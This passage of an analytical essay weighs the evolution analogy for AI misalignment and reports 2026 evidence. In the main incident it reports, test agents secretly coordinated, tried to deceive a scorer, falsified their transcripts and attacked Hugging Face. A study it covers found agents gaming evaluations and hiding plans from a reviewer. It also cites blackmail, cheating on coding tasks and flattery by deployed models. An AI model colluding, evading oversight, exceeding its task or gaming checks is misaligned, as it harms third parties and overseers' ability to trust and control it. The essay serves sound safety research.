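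| 2025 and after | Illustrating or supporting one premise | Designers can check, anticipate and adapt | Examples from AI systems, and premises about faults that appear late or resist repair |

Throughout these years defenders restated one idea, that a process can select for success at something without producing a mind that wants it.

### Clarification or retreat

On a generous reading, defenders have gradually separated their argument from evolution, its best-known illustration. The argument is that many goals can produce the same good results in training, so the results do not reveal which goal a system has. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues made this point with the example of a maze with red doors, which involves no biology. In 2022, Soares gave a separate reason for pessimism alongside the analogy. Someone who had always held this view could give up every claim about how closely evolution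 resembles gradient descent and lose only a vivid example.

A less generous reading is that the pessimists failed to lower their confidence when their evidence weakened. The 2025 book predicts disaster at least as confidently as the essays of 2022 did, although its defenders now claim much less support from evolution. Suppose the human case had raised someone's estimate of the probability of a general tendency towards divergence from 30% to 46%. If she later accepted Pope's view that the human case was almost certain with or without such a tendency, her estimate should have fallen back to just over 30%, unless she had found new evidence.

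Harms answers that his pessimism, like that of Yudkowsky and Soares, comes from years of looking for solutions without finding any. He calls the book an introduction for the general public, and thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors has probably made a mistake. This clears the authors of inconsistency. But if a long and fruitless search justifies their confidence, outsiders need to know how thorough the search was and whether other researchers would have found more, neither of which they can learn from the story of human evolution.

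The generous reading fits the weak claim well, because that claim has hardly changed since 2019, but it fits the strong claim less well. Soares had other grounds for the strong claim in 2022, but he also treated the human case as central, and his defenders did not begin to describe that case as an aid to intuition until critics had attacked it for years.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, founders of the AI company Mechanize, accused Yudkowsky and Soares of offering parables and analogies instead of a theory that data could refute. In the chapter that argues for misalignment, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, but "effectively zero empirical research" on whether current training methods produce alien motives. They want the theory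 to make falsifiable predictions about weaker systems, and do not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it until it acted that way. Barnett and colleagues also object to this argument, comparing it to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the cookies, but nobody takes the possibility of poison seriously without specific evidence.

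We trust the colleague mainly because people share food all the time and hardly any of them are poisoners, so we start with very little suspicion and the cookies do not have to reduce it. Nobody has a comparable record for AIs much more capable than people. But if friendly behaviour is weak evidence about an AI's goals, it leaves both sides roughly where they began, and the pessimists still need a reason to have begun with a high probability of bad goals.

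The book's supplement does list evidence from real systems, including cases in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are all human failings, and that they are rare in the AIs people use every day.

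That reply is hard to reconcile with the charge that nothing could refute the theory. If human-like misbehaviour is evidence for "human drives" over "alien drives", then the alien theory makes a prediction, and Barnett and colleagues believe the prediction has failed. Their complaint is more convincing as a criticism of how pessimists have responded to evidence. They note that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, and have since maintained that their theory was compatible with both.

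When the Effective Altruism Forum republished the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader argued that human-like motives would not make an AI safe, since a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences could also cause a disaster. Another reader defended arguments from logic, saying that some dangerous behaviour is likely to be absent or easy to counter until systems are very capable. This reader added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial, even though it was only meant to show that the behaviour is plausible.

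The second reader is right that logic can reveal a danger before anyone observes it. But estimating how likely that danger is requires premises about real systems, and those premises can be tested. A theory whose only evidence would come from systems too dangerous to test might still be true, but it could not justify near-certainty.

Another comment challenged Barnett and colleagues' claim that gradient descent has much finer control than evolution, which can act only through the genome. The commenter pointed out that developers control a network through a measure of error and a rule for updating parameters, both short enough to fit easily into DNA. The measure and the rule are that short, but developers also choose the training data, which contain far more information than any genome.

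Harms's essay contains evidence for both sides of the dispute about falsifiability. He writes that even if tests found no misbehaviour and everything seemed fine, he would not believe that language models were aligned, because human values are complex and fragile. Barnett and colleagues criticize this attitude. But Harms also makes predictions. The reviewer had argued that if misalignment were the default, current AIs would already have considered takeover in their written reasoning. Harms replied that they would do so only if such thoughts had been useful in training, or if they understood their situation well enough to think of it. For now he expects them to make small, local attempts to gain resources or avoid being shut down. He thinks the first spontaneous thoughts of takeover will sound benevolent, for example that the AI should extend its reach to help everybody, not only its current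 user.

Researchers can look for all of this. If AIs became good strategists and understood their own situation, but still made no such attempts over several years of close observation, Harms's expectations would have been wrong, whatever he concluded about the AIs' values.

It is harder to credit the pessimists with past predictions. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that researchers had described similar failures long before Yudkowsky wrote about evolution. In 1998, two researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In 2004, a Lego robot earned a reward for any action that kept it on a track, and it learned to drive forward along a straight stretch and then reverse. Both cases illustrate the specification problem, and researchers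 found them without needing a theory of evolution. They provide little evidence about inner goals, because each machine did what its reward favoured.

The analogy suggests some predictions about present networks. In the exchange headed *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, Kwa lists, among other parallels, that people who attack neural networks usually beat those who defend them, in a contest like the arms races between species. But we would learn nothing about a network's goals by testing this prediction.

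### Whether direct evidence replaces the analogy

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post that drew comments in 2026, accepts the weak claim but argues that broad comparisons have become almost useless now that researchers can study AI itself. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, so it is reasonable to expect the same of the next one. But it would be absurd to conclude that the war between Russia and Ukraine has had fewer than a million, because almost any direct evidence about that war outweighs the average for all wars. Similarly, someone in 2005 might reasonably have used evolution to guess how AI would turn out, but researchers today can train a system and observe how it behaves in situations unlike its training.

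The post gives an example of how badly reasoning from biology can mislead. In 2015 its author expected any AI capable of intelligent behaviour to have easily observable goals, because intelligence and goals go together in animals. Language models later held intelligent conversations while showing little sign of pursuing any goal.

Sourbut had already accepted that direct evidence would displace the analogy for specific predictions, and many pessimists could agree. But the comparison with a present-day war favours the direct evidence too much, because the dispute is mainly about systems that do not exist yet. A war in its first week is a better comparison. A count of 5,000 casualties so far would be much more informative about what had already happened than an average across wars, but a forecaster would still want to know how other wars had grown. Present AIs are likewise the best evidence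 about present AIs, and forecasts about superintelligence have to extend that evidence to a new situation. Human history might help with this, since our abilities also grew enormously, but it is still one case from a different process.

A commenter on the post objected to its title. In the commenter's view, the real argument is that training a complicated system to make few errors does not determine how the system avoids them, so nobody can make strong inferences about its behaviour in new situations without studying it further. This argument does not refer to evolution, which is only one piece of evidence for it, "maybe the central example". Harms defends the book in the same way. By suggesting further study of the system, the commenter also accepts most of what the post recommends.

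The post rejects the idea that the analogy can still be useful for teaching. It argues that if the comparison is not close enough to prove the strong claim, readers who come to believe that claim because of it only think they understand AI. This seems right about the strong claim. Human evolution accurately illustrates the weak claim, but so do the barn and the red doors, and they do not require anyone to decide how closely DNA resembles a neural network.

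The post also disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's current claim that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but not about genes specifically. It argues that selection favours inherited traits, regardless of how many DNA molecules carry them. Animals do not accumulate spare copies of the genome in every cell, even though the copies would burden them very little. Parents who want descendants like themselves therefore want something close to what selection favours. A reader welcomed this point but observed that people still have far fewer children than they could, though many more than chance would produce. The reader thought that whether to call this aligned or misaligned was a matter of interpretation, but would probably call an AI with the same relationship to its training signal misaligned.

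### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Much stronger direct evidence appeared in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages.

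Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to obtain a "flag", an arbitrary string of data that proves the hack worked. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some noticed that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without hacking anything.

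The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. OpenAI was not using such a check, so submitting a calculated flag would have worked. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the check. They tried to replace the target software with easier versions, interfere with the scorer and falsify their own transcripts. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find out how the scorer worked.

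Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive each agent expressed.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
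| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, added that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the most serious examples, an agent proposed a malicious change to some software and described it misleadingly.

This evidence includes the agents' written reasons as well as their behaviour, but those reasons are not a complete guide to their inner goals. An agent that wants a passing score for its own sake could write the same sentences as one that wants to complete its assignment and treats the score as proof that it has. A third might have learned to keep trying no matter what, without caring much about the score or the assignment. The investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't tell from it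 which description is right.

If the agents did want a passing score, they were unlike most people, who neglect fitness in favour of things that used to accompany it. They would be more like an imaginary species that pursues fitness by every available means. This would be an example of the specification problem. It would still alarm anyone who worries about AI, but it would not be the kind of divergence found in human evolution.

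Some agents' willingness to give up their own chances fits less neatly. Several ended their runs early or risked breaking their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, and one described its contribution as altruistic. If training had rewarded each agent only for its own results, this might be a drive that nobody intended, as in the human case. But many of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a calculated flag, so they had little to lose. One persuaded itself by thinking "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent invented a device for collecting information about the scorer, but deleted it shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too high.

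The incident counts against the most reassuring parts of Barnett and colleagues' essay. The essay described harmful behaviour as rare, but of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but knowing what people would want did not stop them. These agents were unusual, though. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and the ones on the board had already found a way to cheat together. They also weren't plotting to kill anyone, the behaviour that Barnett and colleagues thought the pessimists' theory would most naturally predict.

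The Hugging Face attack fits Harms's expectations better, since the agents gathered passwords and computing resources for a limited purpose. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it "a major warning shot". A commenter there suggested that a system that tries very hard to complete a task will find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence whoever evaluates it. This simple explanation attributes the danger to determined pursuit of an ordinary goal, and an observer could have reached it without thinking about evolution.

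### Automated repairs for ten kinds of failure

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the other important result of that August, is more encouraging. It tested whether AI agents could find ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other AI models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours.

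The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each failure. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had therefore closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that closed half of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving only one. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

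For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested further also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost every comparison they reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. Experienced human researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one each time. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts while the humans could not revise their proposals.

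In an early test on a much stronger system, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in an audit of all ten failures, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples.

These results are relevant to the claim that developers can make only shallow repairs. Repairs that only taught a model to pass particular tests should have failed on the unseen benchmark, and these did not. But when Chen and colleagues had the agents improve scores on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Critics can take this difference as evidence that varied training gives good results in new situations. Pessimists can reply that somebody had to choose the variety, and that nobody knows how to choose it for situations no one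 has imagined.

Chen and colleagues' system reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two runs on flattery, which they used to test parts of the system, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. They measured only behaviour, so a model that stops lying in their tests might have come to value honesty, or might have learned a narrower rule that covers the tests and similar cases. Success on unseen benchmarks makes very narrow rules less likely, but many goals could still produce the same results. Chen and colleagues also did not examine whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

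Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 proposed methods for cheating. In most cases an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but some agents copied the format of the benchmarks or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods reported as the best involved cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on reward could do more damage by manipulating evaluations or choosing only favourable runs.

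Yudkowsky, Soares, Pope and Byrnes all published their main statements on the evolution analogy before these two reports. Anyone who uses the reports to defend or attack the analogy is therefore extending both sides' arguments, and has to say which claim the new evidence supports.

The two results are compatible because their circumstances were so different. Most of the repairs involved small models, well-understood faults and short tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days, often on impossible tasks, and could recruit hundreds of others. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only during long periods of independent work, where each experiment takes much longer and progress will be slower. They propose tools that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test that a model cannot easily recognize. The Hugging Face transcripts would be suitable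 for this. Critics would have much better evidence that repairs carry over to new situations if training on other failures made agents refuse to join such an attack, but the result would favour the pessimists if agents refused only after training on that attack.
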